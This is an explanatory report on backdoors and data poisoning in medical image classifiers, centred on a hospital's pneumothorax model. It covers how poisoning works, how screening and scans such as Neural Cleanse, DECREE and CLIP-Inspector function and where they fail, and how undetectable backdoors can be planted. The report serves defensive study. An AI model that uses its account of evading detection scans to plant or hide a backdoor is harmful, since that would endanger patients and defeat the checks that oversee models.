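In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small network that could already read handwritten digits. They used 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2%, so extra data alone did not explain the increase.

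This is likely because the poisoned data fit two rules. Every 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to label those digits 7 and ignore the patch. The ordinary images rule that out, so the network learns to associate the patch with 7 and also labels other digits 7 when they have the patch.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The backdoor's strength L, from 0 to 1, is

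L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂))

where n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how much evidence the model needs before it blames the task or the trigger. With their illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. They built the formula to explain tests on language models, where the effect was larger. In one of them, a backdoor's success rose from 0% to 72% with those same numbers of examples.

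The formula doesn't explain every result. With enough poisoned examples, one language model learned the backdoor without any clean data. Extra clean data weakened the backdoor again once training batches contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. This suggests that both the number and the share of poisoned examples matter, at least in language models.

Feng and colleagues had already used contrast on purpose to make their backdoor more selective, and so harder to set off by accident. At first, patterns borrowed from other photographs also set it off 83% of the time. After they added images that carried those patterns but kept their correct labels, the figure fell to 7%, while the real trigger still worked.

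The digit result should not alarm a hospital too much. On the digits 0 to 4, which the researchers had poisoned, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean images. A normal training set also contains plenty of unmarked images of every class, so it already provides the contrast with the marked ones. The practical risk is in testing a supplier's batch by itself, because a trial model trained only on that batch might show almost no backdoor. Adding the hospital's own clean radiographs could then make the backdoor appear. The hospital group should therefore screen the combined training set, even if it has already checked each part.

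### The case for and against freezing the encoder

If the encoder is frozen, poisoned images can change only the small part of the model that the hospital trains. That part can learn a trigger only if the trigger shows up in the encoder's features. A corner patch that barely affects those features gives the classifier very little to learn from.

Freezing a model's encoders weakened the backdoor attack in some of the *BAPLe* experiments. The researchers trained each model on images with a simple patch trigger, once with full fine-tuning and once with frozen encoders and a trainable prompt. For QuiltNet on colorectal tissue, freezing cut the attack's success from 83.9% to 15.1%. With nine classes, a trigger that did nothing could score as much as 11%, so the attack had almost failed. For BioMedCLIP on COVID-19 radiographs, however, freezing raised success from 62.7% to 97.5%. Overall, freezing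 lowered the attack's success in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in the other five. Freezing protects even less against an attacker who can tune the trigger to the encoder, as the prompt attack does.

Freezing the encoder also preserves any backdoor already in it. Full fine-tuning may erase that backdoor, but it lets the hospital's own data change every weight. The choice therefore depends on whether a team trusts its encoder or its training data more. The hospital group knows the history of its radiographs better than that of its encoder, so full fine-tuning still looks like the better choice, provided the group checks its data. A hospital that has a well-documented encoder but buys its labels from an outside company might reasonably freeze the encoder instead.

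### Screening the training set

Two standard methods look for poisoned images by their effect on the network. In both, the team trains the model on the suspect data, records the features a late layer produces for each training image, and examines one labelled class at a time. If somebody has relabelled pneumothorax images containing the trigger as normal, the "normal" class contains two kinds of image, and their features may differ.

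**Spectral signatures** ranks the images in a class by how far they lie from the average along the direction in which the class varies most. If aᵢ is the list of features for image i, ā is the average for the class and v is that direction (the top singular vector of the centred features), the score is

sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

Suppose a single number describes each image, 0 for clean and 1 for poisoned. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the average is 0.1. A clean image scores (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and a poisoned one scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so the poisoned images rank highest.

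**Activation clustering** reduces each image's features to ten numbers and sorts the class into two groups with k-means, a procedure that keeps moving two centre points until each image belongs to the nearer one. The smaller group is the suspect. But k-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the method needs a rule for when to take the smaller one seriously. In the 2026 fusion test, the rule was to flag every image in the smaller group if that group made up no more than 35% of the class:

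fᵢ = 1 if image i is in the smaller group and (size of smaller group ÷ size of class) ≤ 0.35; otherwise fᵢ = 0

The fusion test combined the two methods. It converted each spectral score to a percentile rank within its class, rᵢ, and averaged that with the flag:

gᵢ = ½ rᵢ + ½ fᵢ

The table gives averages over five runs. AUROC here is the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one.

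| Dataset, share poisoned | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
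| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

On the radiographs, clustering found nearly every poisoned image and raised no false alarms in the runs without poison. Combining the methods added little.

The falling spectral scores on PneumoniaMNIST are misleading. Percentile ranks put some images at the top of every class, even a class with no poison. With 10% poisoning, even a perfect ranking within the target class would give an overall AUROC of only about 0.90, and the measured figure was 0.894. The spectral method had therefore found almost all of the poison, but the conversion to ranks hid this. A stricter rule that required both methods to agree had a similar flaw. It accepted only the top 10% of each class, so in one run with 235 poisoned images in a target class of 1,449, it could catch at most 145 of them, which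 is how many it caught. A team that uses these methods should look at the scores class by class.

The last row of the table shows a real failure. The rule flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 images. Poisoning 10% of the set moves 5,000 images from the other classes into the target class, which then holds 10,000, half of them poisoned. If k-means separates poisoned and clean images correctly, each group makes up 50% of the class, which is above the 35% limit, so the rule flags nothing. The author considers this explanation likely but unconfirmed, because the test did not record how k-means divided the class.

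In general, if the target class originally makes up a share q of the dataset and the attacker poisons a share p, the poisoned part of that class is

p ÷ (q + p)

With q = 0.10 and p = 0.05, this is 33.3%, just under the limit. Clustering caught 96% of the poisoned examples but would have missed a slightly larger attack.

The author has no explanation for why the spectral method failed at the same point, but the one-number example suggests one. If half the class is poisoned, the average is 0.5, so clean and poisoned images are equally far from it and both score 0.25. The method picks out images by their distance from the average, so it could not separate the two kinds. This explanation would need checking against the actual features.

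Counting the labels would have exposed this attack, since one class had grown to 10,000 images while the other nine averaged about 4,400. A team should also check the size of both groups in every class, even if the rule flags nothing. A nearly even split can have a harmless cause, such as half the images coming from portable machines, but someone should investigate it.

The hospital group has the opposite problem because its likely target class, "no pneumothorax", makes up 95% of the data. If an attacker poisons 1% of the dataset, the formula puts the poisoned share of that class at 0.01 ÷ 0.96, or about 1%. With 50 poisoned images, the share would be about 0.3%. The lowest share in the fusion test was 3.7%. Among 19,000 normal radiographs, k-means may well divide the images by sex or by type of X-ray machine and leave the poisoned ones scattered across both groups. If the attacker wanted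 false alarms instead, the target class would start at 5% of the data, and the 35% rule would stop working at around 540 poisoned images.

The test was also limited to tiny images, a small network and a plain white square. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering raised no false alarms in three runs but flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two, for reasons the author could not identify. Khan and colleagues found that images with their trigger did not form a single cluster, probably because the backdoor depends partly on the prompt, so a method that examines only image features could miss them. Screening takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but a clean result would give little assurance that the group's data are free of poisoned images.

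### Who can change labels, and where images come from

Checking the images and labels against their originals is probably more useful to the hospital group than any statistical method. The group can export the 20,000 radiographs from the picture archive again and compare them pixel by pixel with the training copies, which would expose a trigger added after export. It can also compare each label with the radiologist's original report. If the report describes a pneumothorax but the image is labelled as having none, a person should look at the image. To get past both checks, an attacker would have to alter the archive and the report as well, or put a physical marker in front of the detector and falsify the report.

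The group should also ensure that staff who can edit image files cannot edit labels, because an attacker needs both permissions. The labelling software should record who made each change and when. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among the people whose jobs routinely give them access to training data. They also warn that building a model in-house does not protect against these insiders, and that a hospital usually has a smaller security team than a large vendor.

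A second radiologist can re-read a random sample to check the labels. If somebody has relabelled 200 of the 20,000 images, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 were relabelled, the sample would have to be nearly 1,200 for the same chance. One wrong label is weak evidence of tampering, because honest mistakes are common. A cluster of wrong labels from one account, week or supplier is more suspicious, but the group can see it only if it has recorded the account, date and supplier for every image.

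The group should keep the same record for outside data, such as a public collection or another hospital's radiographs. It should keep the source attached to each image so that it can remove the whole batch and retrain if it finds a problem. It should also consider whether it needs the batch at all, because it usually has no access to the original archive or reports and so can't make the comparisons that protect its own images.

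Screening the group's own data would not reveal a backdoor that a contractor planted during fine-tuning. The contract can require the contractor to hand over the exact training set, code and settings, so that the group can screen that set and have someone else repeat the training. Since the retrained model won't match the contractor's file exactly, the group should use the retrained model instead. For a model of this size, the extra computing should cost little compared with the time radiologists have already spent on the labels.

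## Scanning a model for backdoors before clinical use

A hospital can scan a model without its training data, using only the finished weights and a small set of images. Most scans search for a pattern that behaves like a trigger and flag the model if they find one that works suspiciously well. These scans are worth running, but the best-known one can never flag a two-class model like the hospital group's, even if it contains a backdoor.

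### Rebuilding the trigger with Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scan that looks for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign every image to a given class, and repeats the search for each class. This approach is called trigger inversion. It can reveal a backdoor because the trigger alone is enough to redirect every image in a backdoored network, whereas an untampered network usually needs a large change.

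For a class t, the scan starts with a random pattern p and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. It adds the pattern to a clean image x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The scan then leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts m and p to reduce

loss = (error in getting f(x′) = t) + λ × (sum of m)

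The first term rewards a pattern that works, the second rewards a small one, and λ sets the balance between them. Jin and colleagues ran the scan with 300 adjustments per class. The size of the recovered pattern is the sum of the values in the final mask.

Once it has a size for every class, the scan checks whether the smallest is an outlier. Let M be the median size and D the median distance of the sizes from M. Then

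index = (M − smallest size) ÷ (1.4826 × D)

The constant 1.4826 lets the index be read roughly as a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The scan flags a model as backdoored if the index is above 2, and the class with the smallest pattern is the suspected target. The code for Neural Cleanse comes with a tampered road-sign model for which the median size is 64.47, the denominator is 13.24 and the smallest size is 16.12. The index is (64.47 − 16.12) ÷ 13.24 = 3.65, so the scan flags the model.

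The size of the recovered pattern matters because the search nearly always finds a pattern that works. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on models that classify everyday photographs. The pattern recovered for one class in an untampered model worked 99.6% of the time, which was as well as the patterns from the tampered models worked. But its size was 9,875, compared with 575 in a model with a visible blended trigger and 3,836 in a model with a much fainter one.

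The main weakness of Neural Cleanse is its reliance on trigger size. It measures size by how much of the image the trigger's mask covers, so a trigger that faintly changes every pixel does not count as small. The scan may then recover a different pattern, or no pattern that stands out.

### Scanning an encoder, and learning from known models

A downloaded encoder may have no classes to compare. DECREE, a scan from 2023, instead looks for the effect that *BadEncoder* produces, in which all triggered images get nearly the same features. It searches for the smallest patch that makes the features of different images almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means that two lists of features point in exactly the same direction). It then calculates

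P = (sum of mask) ÷ (number of pixels)

and reports a backdoor if P is below 0.10. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a square about 70 pixels wide. DECREE needs no labels, so the hospital group could run it on the day it downloads a network. However, a backdoor that is dormant at that point may not make the features collapse, which would leave DECREE with nothing to find.

To use MNTD, the tester trains many clean models and many backdoored ones, then trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to distinguish the two groups. In their test, Yang and colleagues built 200 models of each kind and trained 50 meta-classifiers on them. The method compares whole models, so the number of classes does not matter. But the hospital group would have to fine-tune several hundred networks from base networks it already trusted, and the meta-classifier might still miss a backdoor unlike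 the ones in its examples.

### CLIP-Inspector

CLIP-Inspector looks for backdoors in models that match images with text. It targets a kind of prompt learning in which a small network adjusts the prompt to suit each image. The attacker puts the backdoor in that network and leaves the image and text encoders clean, so a scan of the encoders alone would miss it.

Like Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern δ for each class c, but it limits how much the pattern can change each pixel instead of how many pixels it covers. The limit is 4 brightness levels out of 255. Within that limit, the scan tries to raise the class's score above that of its strongest rival:

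margin = average over images of [score of c on x + δ − highest other score on x + δ]

The scan searches for a backdoor pattern using 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to the model's task, making 32 adjustments per class. It then tests the pattern on other photographs. The search is tightly limited, so it usually fails for a class without a backdoor. In one comparison, the recovered pattern worked 7.5% of the time on an untampered model and 94.7% of the time on a backdoored one.

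For each class, the scan combines the pattern's success rate with the average loss during the search, which is lower when the search was easy:

S = z(success rate) − z(loss)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average across all classes. The scan standardises S across the classes in the same way and flags the model if the highest standardised value is at least 2.

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models trained on ten sets of non-medical photographs, including everyday and satellite images. CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and 1 of the 10 clean ones, and it identified the correct target class in 37 cases. On the same models, Neural Cleanse identified the correct class in only 4 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 140 classes. CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 classes in less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse.

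All three mistakes occurred on collections whose classes were hard for the models to distinguish, such as types of aircraft. Jindal and colleagues argue that nobody would bother to backdoor such an inaccurate model. Their argument is less reassuring in medicine, where the clean prompt in Khan and colleagues' test classified only 58.5% of mixed chest radiographs correctly.

Jindal and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the scan and trains the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. This training cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 64%. They count 8 of these 10 models as detected. But they discard one result because the recovered pattern worked less than half the time, and the same rule should exclude a second, which would leave seven detected.

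### Why outlier tests fail with two classes

The hospital group's model has two classes, so Neural Cleanse would recover two patterns. Suppose the pattern for "no pneumothorax" has a size of 20 and the one for "pneumothorax" a size of 2,000. This would look like strong evidence of a backdoor that hides disease. But the median of two numbers is their midpoint, here 1,010, and both sizes are 990 away from it, so D is also 990:

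index = 990 ÷ (1.4826 × 990) = 0.67

The 990s cancel, as would the distances for any other pair of unequal sizes, so the index is always 0.67, below the threshold of 2. A vendor could truthfully report that its two-class product had passed Neural Cleanse, but the result would not show whether the model had a backdoor. Lowering the threshold does not help, because clean and backdoored models get the same index.

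CLIP-Inspector has the same problem. With two classes, one is always exactly one standard deviation above the average and the other one below, so the highest score is 1. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with the help of known clean and backdoored models, but no threshold can separate models that all score 1. With n classes the highest possible score is √(n − 1), so a model needs at least five classes to reach 2. (Some of the published scores are as high as 13.3 for 50 classes, where this formula allows at most 7. The software may therefore use S before the second standardisation, but with two classes that number is almost as uninformative.)

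Testers may be able to get around this with models that match images with text, because these models accept any class name. A tester could add findings such as "rib fracture" and "pleural effusion" until there were enough classes to compare. Nobody appears to have tested this on a medical model, and it would not work for an ordinary classifier with two fixed outputs.

A better solution is to judge each class by itself. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, give disease diagnosis as an example of a two-class task that earlier scans could not handle. Their test relies on how well a change that works on one image works on others. For the hospital group it would go like this:

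1. Take 20 clean radiographs that the model correctly labels "pneumothorax".
2. For the first radiograph, find the smallest change that makes the model answer "no pneumothorax".
3. Apply that change to the other 19 and note which of them also change to "no pneumothorax".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from new random starting points, adding any further images that change, until four rounds in a row add none. Record the share of the 19 that changed at least once.
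5. Do the same for the other 19 radiographs and average the 20 shares.

Xiang and colleagues call this average the expected transferability (ET), and they report a backdoor if it is above ½. In a clean model, the smallest change for one image tends to work only on that image. In a backdoored model, the search may find the trigger, which works on nearly all images.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. Pick two images at random. Let A be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and B the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − A − B, the change works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction accounts for half of them. So

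ET = A + ½(1 − A − B) = ½ + ½(A − B)

ET is above ½ exactly when A is larger than B. This holds for any model, but the claim that B is larger in clean models rests mostly on experiments. Xiang and colleagues prove that claim only for a simplified linear classifier.

Xiang and colleagues tested two versions of the search on two-class tasks built from six public collections of digits, clothing and everyday photographs. The version for faint triggers caught 136 of 145 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 145 clean ones. The version for patches caught 103 of 105, with 14 false alarms on the same 145 clean models. A hospital would not know the type of trigger, so it would have to run both versions and should expect false alarms on about 10% of clean models.

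This is the most suitable published scan for the hospital group, which can easily supply the 20 images per class it requires. But false alarms could be more common on radiographs. Chest images resemble each other much more than everyday photographs do, so a change that fools a clean model on one may fool it on many. A model that relies on chest tubes might also set off an alarm, though the group would want to know about that reliance anyway. The scan may miss a large, conspicuous trigger, because the smallest change that alters the model's answer could be something else.

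### Results on dormant backdoors

The table shows how many tampered models each scan flagged in tests on Poison-then-Hide and BadBone.

| Scan | Models scanned | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Poison-then-Hide, before fine-tuning | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | Poison-then-Hide, after fine-tuning | 1 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| DECREE | Poison-then-Hide, before fine-tuning | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
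| DECREE | Poison-then-Hide, after fine-tuning | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| CLIP-Inspector | Poison-then-Hide, CLIP networks | 5 of 5 | not reported |
| Neural Cleanse | BadBone, with a prompt | 0 of 6 | not reported |
| ABS | BadBone, with a prompt | 0 of 6 | not reported |
| MNTD | BadBone, with a prompt | 2 of 6 | not reported |

None of these tests used medical images. The BadBone models classified everyday objects, and Jin and colleagues report scanning only their aerial-photograph models, not their models for lymph-node slides.

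The scans of Poison-then-Hide before fine-tuning were unlikely to detect the backdoor because it was still dormant. The misses after fine-tuning are more worrying because the backdoor was active by then. The one alarm from Neural Cleanse was probably luck, since the true target class was not among the five that the scan rated most suspicious.

CLIP-Inspector detected all five backdoored models, which is encouraging, but with so few models its true detection rate could be as low as about 48%. Jin and colleagues also had to adapt the scan, originally designed for prompt learning, and they report no results for clean CLIP networks. Without those results, it is unclear whether the adapted scan recognises backdoors or simply flags most fine-tuned networks.

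Neural Cleanse should have had a better chance with BadBone, whose trigger is a small white square, but its index was between 1.03 and 1.45 on all six models. In three of the six, the trigger causes various wrong answers instead of a single target class, so a search for one target class was unlikely to catch those. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the output strongly towards one class, then tries to rebuild a trigger from them. It classified all six models as clean.

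The MNTD results depended on the type of network. On the two tampered BiT networks, 98% and 100% of the meta-classifiers flagged a backdoor, compared with 2% to 40% on the four ResNets. The method may have reacted to something about BiT itself, and scanning an untampered BiT network would have shown whether it did. Yang and colleagues also tried three methods for removing backdoors (NAD, CLP and D-BR). Only CLP stopped the attack, but it cut accuracy on the user's task from 77.5% to 52.1%.

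The hospital group should still scan both the download, which may reveal cruder tampering, and the fine-tuned model that it will install.

### How far published detection rates carry over

Most published detection rates come from conditions much easier than a hospital's. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them from leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Just 58% of the papers covered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

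Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments. Many defences that worked on images of digits failed on ImageNet, because either the backdoor survived or the model became useless. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the results varied widely for more than half of the defences. They used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made some look worse than they are. But a hospital that has never seen the trigger would have little basis for choosing better settings.

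Most of those experiments tested defences that clean the data or repair the model, but a smaller one compared three scans, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. The scans detected successful BadNets-type attacks on several kinds of network but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled. Unicorn could not process greyscale images without modification, which would be a problem with radiographs.

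TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019, tested detectors more strictly. Research teams received large sets of models labelled as backdoored or clean, and NIST then ran their detectors on models the teams had not seen. The best detectors did well on several sets of image classifiers. This is better evidence than a test in which the same people plant the backdoors and look for them. However, the unseen models were made by the same process as the labelled ones, so a detector could learn patterns specific to that process. A hospital could not train a detector this way, because it has no labelled examples from the person who might have attacked its model.

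The hospital group's model differs from the usual test models in almost every way that seems to matter. It reads large greyscale images, has two classes (one of them rare), and was fine-tuned from someone else's network. Published detection rates are still useful for choosing between scans, but they probably overestimate the chance that a scan would catch a backdoor in this model.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

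Better engineering may improve these rates, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in two settings that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. "Undetectable" means that no test that runs in a practical time can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

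The first result applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can submit images and see the answers but cannot inspect the weights. The attacker adds a component that reads part of the input as a message with a digital signature and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. This is a cryptographic version of the trigger detector in Gu and colleagues' thought experiment. A tester who had the weights might notice the extra component. But if a vendor let a hospital use its model only through a server, the hospital could not rule out such a backdoor, however many images it tested.

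The second result is stronger because it holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. However, it covers a much narrower class of networks, those with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly altered distribution that conceals a secret direction, then trains the final layer honestly. Shifting an image slightly in that direction changes the network's answer. For one type of network, finding the alteration would require solving a high-dimensional lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For the other, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem, is hard.

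Diagnostic networks such as ResNet-50 and RAD-DINO have many layers, and training sets the weights in all of them, so the theorem does not show that a backdoor in one would be undetectable. But if the theorem's cryptographic assumptions hold, no practical scan can be guaranteed to work on every possible network. The failures on Poison-then-Hide and BadBone have more ordinary causes, and better scans may fix them.

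A backdoor may be removable even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that do this without first deciding whether a backdoor exists. The simplest case is a model f that is supposed to calculate a linear function. To estimate the correct answer for an input x, the user picks a random r and calculates f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x) for a linear function. Both inputs look random, so neither is likely to carry the trigger, and the user can repeat the calculation with many values of r and combine the results.

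The proofs hold only if the true answers follow a known mathematical form, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody knows of such a form for the relation between a radiograph's pixels and the presence of a pneumothorax. For example, adding two radiographs together does not produce a third with a predictable diagnosis. The guarantee therefore does not extend to diagnostic imaging, at least for now.

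### How to report a scan

A scan report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the scan and judge what it could have missed. "The model passed a backdoor scan" is too vague to help whoever approves the model. The table shows what the hospital group might record, with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| File scanned | Fine-tuned model, rounded to 16 bits, hash e85c |
| Method and version | Expected transferability, both searches; version and hash of the code |
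| Images | 20 radiographs per class from the test set, with a list of their hashes |
| Settings | Threshold ½; stop after four rounds without change; three complete runs |
| Highest result for "no pneumothorax" as target | 0.31 |
| Highest result for "pneumothorax" as target | 0.38 |
| Alarms on known clean models | 1 of 10 |
| Alarms on models with planted test backdoors | 8 of 10 |
| Running time | 9 hours on one graphics card |

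The hash links the result to one file in the custody record, so the group should scan again whenever the file changes. The raw results are more informative than a verdict because a reader can see that 0.38 is closer to the threshold than 0.02. A reader can also recognize a meaningless test, such as Neural Cleanse on a two-class model, where the index is always 0.67.

The clean models are the most important comparison and the one researchers most often leave out. The group could make them by fine-tuning base networks from several unrelated publishers on its own radiographs. It cannot be certain that these networks are clean, but they are unlikely to all contain the same backdoor. Ten models is a bare minimum, because even if the scan raises no alarms on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

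A scan's false-alarm rate affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scan catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and probably the one with the backdoor, so about 99% of alarms would be false. After an alarm, the group should repeat the scan with different images and examine the recovered pattern before accusing a supplier.

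If the scan catches 95% of backdoors, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor in the same example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000. If the attacker had used a method that the scan never catches, as seems to be the case when DECREE is used against Poison-then-Hide, the chance would stay at about 1 in 1,000. The group should therefore also plant several types of test backdoor in copies of its own model, scan those copies on an isolated machine, and delete them afterwards.

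A hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot do any of this, because trigger inversion requires the weights and vendors rarely release them. It can ask the vendor for the same table, ideally from a scan done by an outside laboratory. The hash in the vendor's report should match the hash of the version the hospital installs.

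## Designing acceptance tests that ordinary clinical validation leaves out

A clean scan of the model can't rule out a backdoor, so the hospital group also has to test how the model behaves on images. In local acceptance testing, which two US imaging societies (ACR and SIIM) cover in a joint text, a hospital checks that a model performs as agreed on the hospital's own images. This normally means measuring sensitivity and specificity on a representative sample. A tampered model can pass because such a sample contains few or no images with the trigger.

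### Why the averages look normal

Let s be the share of studies that carry the trigger and k the share of detections that the trigger suppresses. The group's model normally detects 90% of 2,500 pneumothoraces a year, so

extra misses a year = 2,500 × 0.90 × s × k

sensitivity in use = 0.90 × (1 − s × k)

chance that 100 positive test images include the trigger = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰⁰

The table sets k at 98%.

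| Share of studies with the trigger | Extra misses a year | Sensitivity in use | Chance that 100 positive test images include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 89.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22 | 89.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 220 | 81.2% | over 99.9% |

In the top row, the test set will probably contain no triggered positives. If it contains one, the model finds 89 pneumothoraces instead of 90, a difference nobody would question. Even the 9.5% chance of including one is too high, because it is based on the trigger being as common in the test set as in clinical use. An attacker who adds the trigger by editing image files has no reason to edit the test images.

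Nwadike and colleagues measured this effect by mixing triggered radiographs into their test set. Their backdoored model's best AUROC was 0.852 when 0.1% of the test images carried the trigger and 0.847 when 1% did, about the same as on clean images. The only clear drop was at 10%, where it fell to 0.761.

The trigger in the bottom row could be the characteristic noise, or another signature, of a scanner that takes 10% of the studies. The model would then find about 81 of the 100 test pneumothoraces. With so few positives, the true sensitivity could be from about 72% to 87%, and a group that had agreed to accept a sensitivity of 80% would approve the model. Splitting the same results by scanner would reveal the fault, because the model would find about 81 of the 90 cases from other scanners and probably none of the 10 from this one. But if the group had drawn its test images from a site without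 that scanner, it would have measured 90% and missed the fault.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the group tests n images and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a group that tests 300 images without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

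The rule applies only to images like those in the sample. If none of the 300 images contains the trigger, the result does not bound the failure rate among images that do. The 300 images must also be independent, so three images from each of 100 patients would not count as 300 independent images.

Drug safety has the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that a side effect's absence from a trial does not show that the drug never causes it, and notes that the rule also works within subgroups such as age bands. If the hospital group had ten scanners and wanted a 1% limit for each, it would need 300 positive images per scanner, or 3,000 in all, which is more than a year's supply.

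Detecting a backdoor that hides nearly every positive takes far fewer images than measuring sensitivity precisely. If a model with 90% sensitivity makes its errors independently, the chance that it misses three positives in a row is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Testers can therefore look for drastic failures in many small groups of images, even if each group is too small for a precise measurement.

The table lists five tests that the group could add to its ordinary validation.

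| Test | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by scanner, site and marker | A trigger that some images already carry | A trigger absent from the test images | Finding about ten positives for each subgroup |
| Adding or removing marks and borders | A trigger that resembles a mark the testers try | Patterns that nobody thinks of trying | A few days of programming |
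| Compression and resampling | A trigger tied to how one site processes images | Most patterns that an attacker adds on purpose | Very little |
| Independent reference model | A backdoor in one of the two base networks | Poisoned training images used for both models | A second round of fine-tuning, and radiologists' time to review disagreements |
| Sequestered test set | A supplier who has seen the test images or reports false results | A trigger absent from the set | Newly labelled images for each round |

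### Results by scanner, site and marker

The DICOM file for each radiograph normally names the scanner and its software version, so the group can automatically sort most of its results by scanner and version. The group should also sort them by the style of side marker, any text burned into the image, and visible devices such as chest tubes.

A poor result from one scanner does not prove tampering. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used 22,673 Swiss mammograms to test a commercial program that nobody suspected of containing a backdoor. With the same cut-off score for every machine, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers imaged on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% of those imaged on Philips machines. The Philips figure rests on 35 cancers, so the true value could be anywhere from 48% to 81%.

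The explanation appears to be ordinary. The program generally gave Philips images lower scores, with a median of 3 out of 100, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. According to the maker, most of the program's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. When Blum and colleagues lowered the cut-off for Philips images from 23 to 16, sensitivity rose to 77.1%.

In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, another mammography program had a sensitivity of 90.1% on one manufacturer's machines and 81.8% on another's. Its AUROC was almost identical on the two (0.93 and 0.92), so it separated cancers from normal images about equally well on both, and a different cut-off could have closed much of the gap. A backdoor that hides disease would usually lower the AUROC for the affected scanner too, because it gives diseased cases scores as low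 as those of normal ones. The group should therefore compare AUROC as well as sensitivity. Sensitivity can also vary little between manufacturers. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, it ranged from 76.9% to 79.9% across three makes of scanner in the UK.

Sorting by manufacturer alone may be too coarse. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and found a wide range of software versions and processing settings, but did not measure how these affect AI. In the dataset described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026), one software version accounted for 46% of the studies and another for less than 1%.

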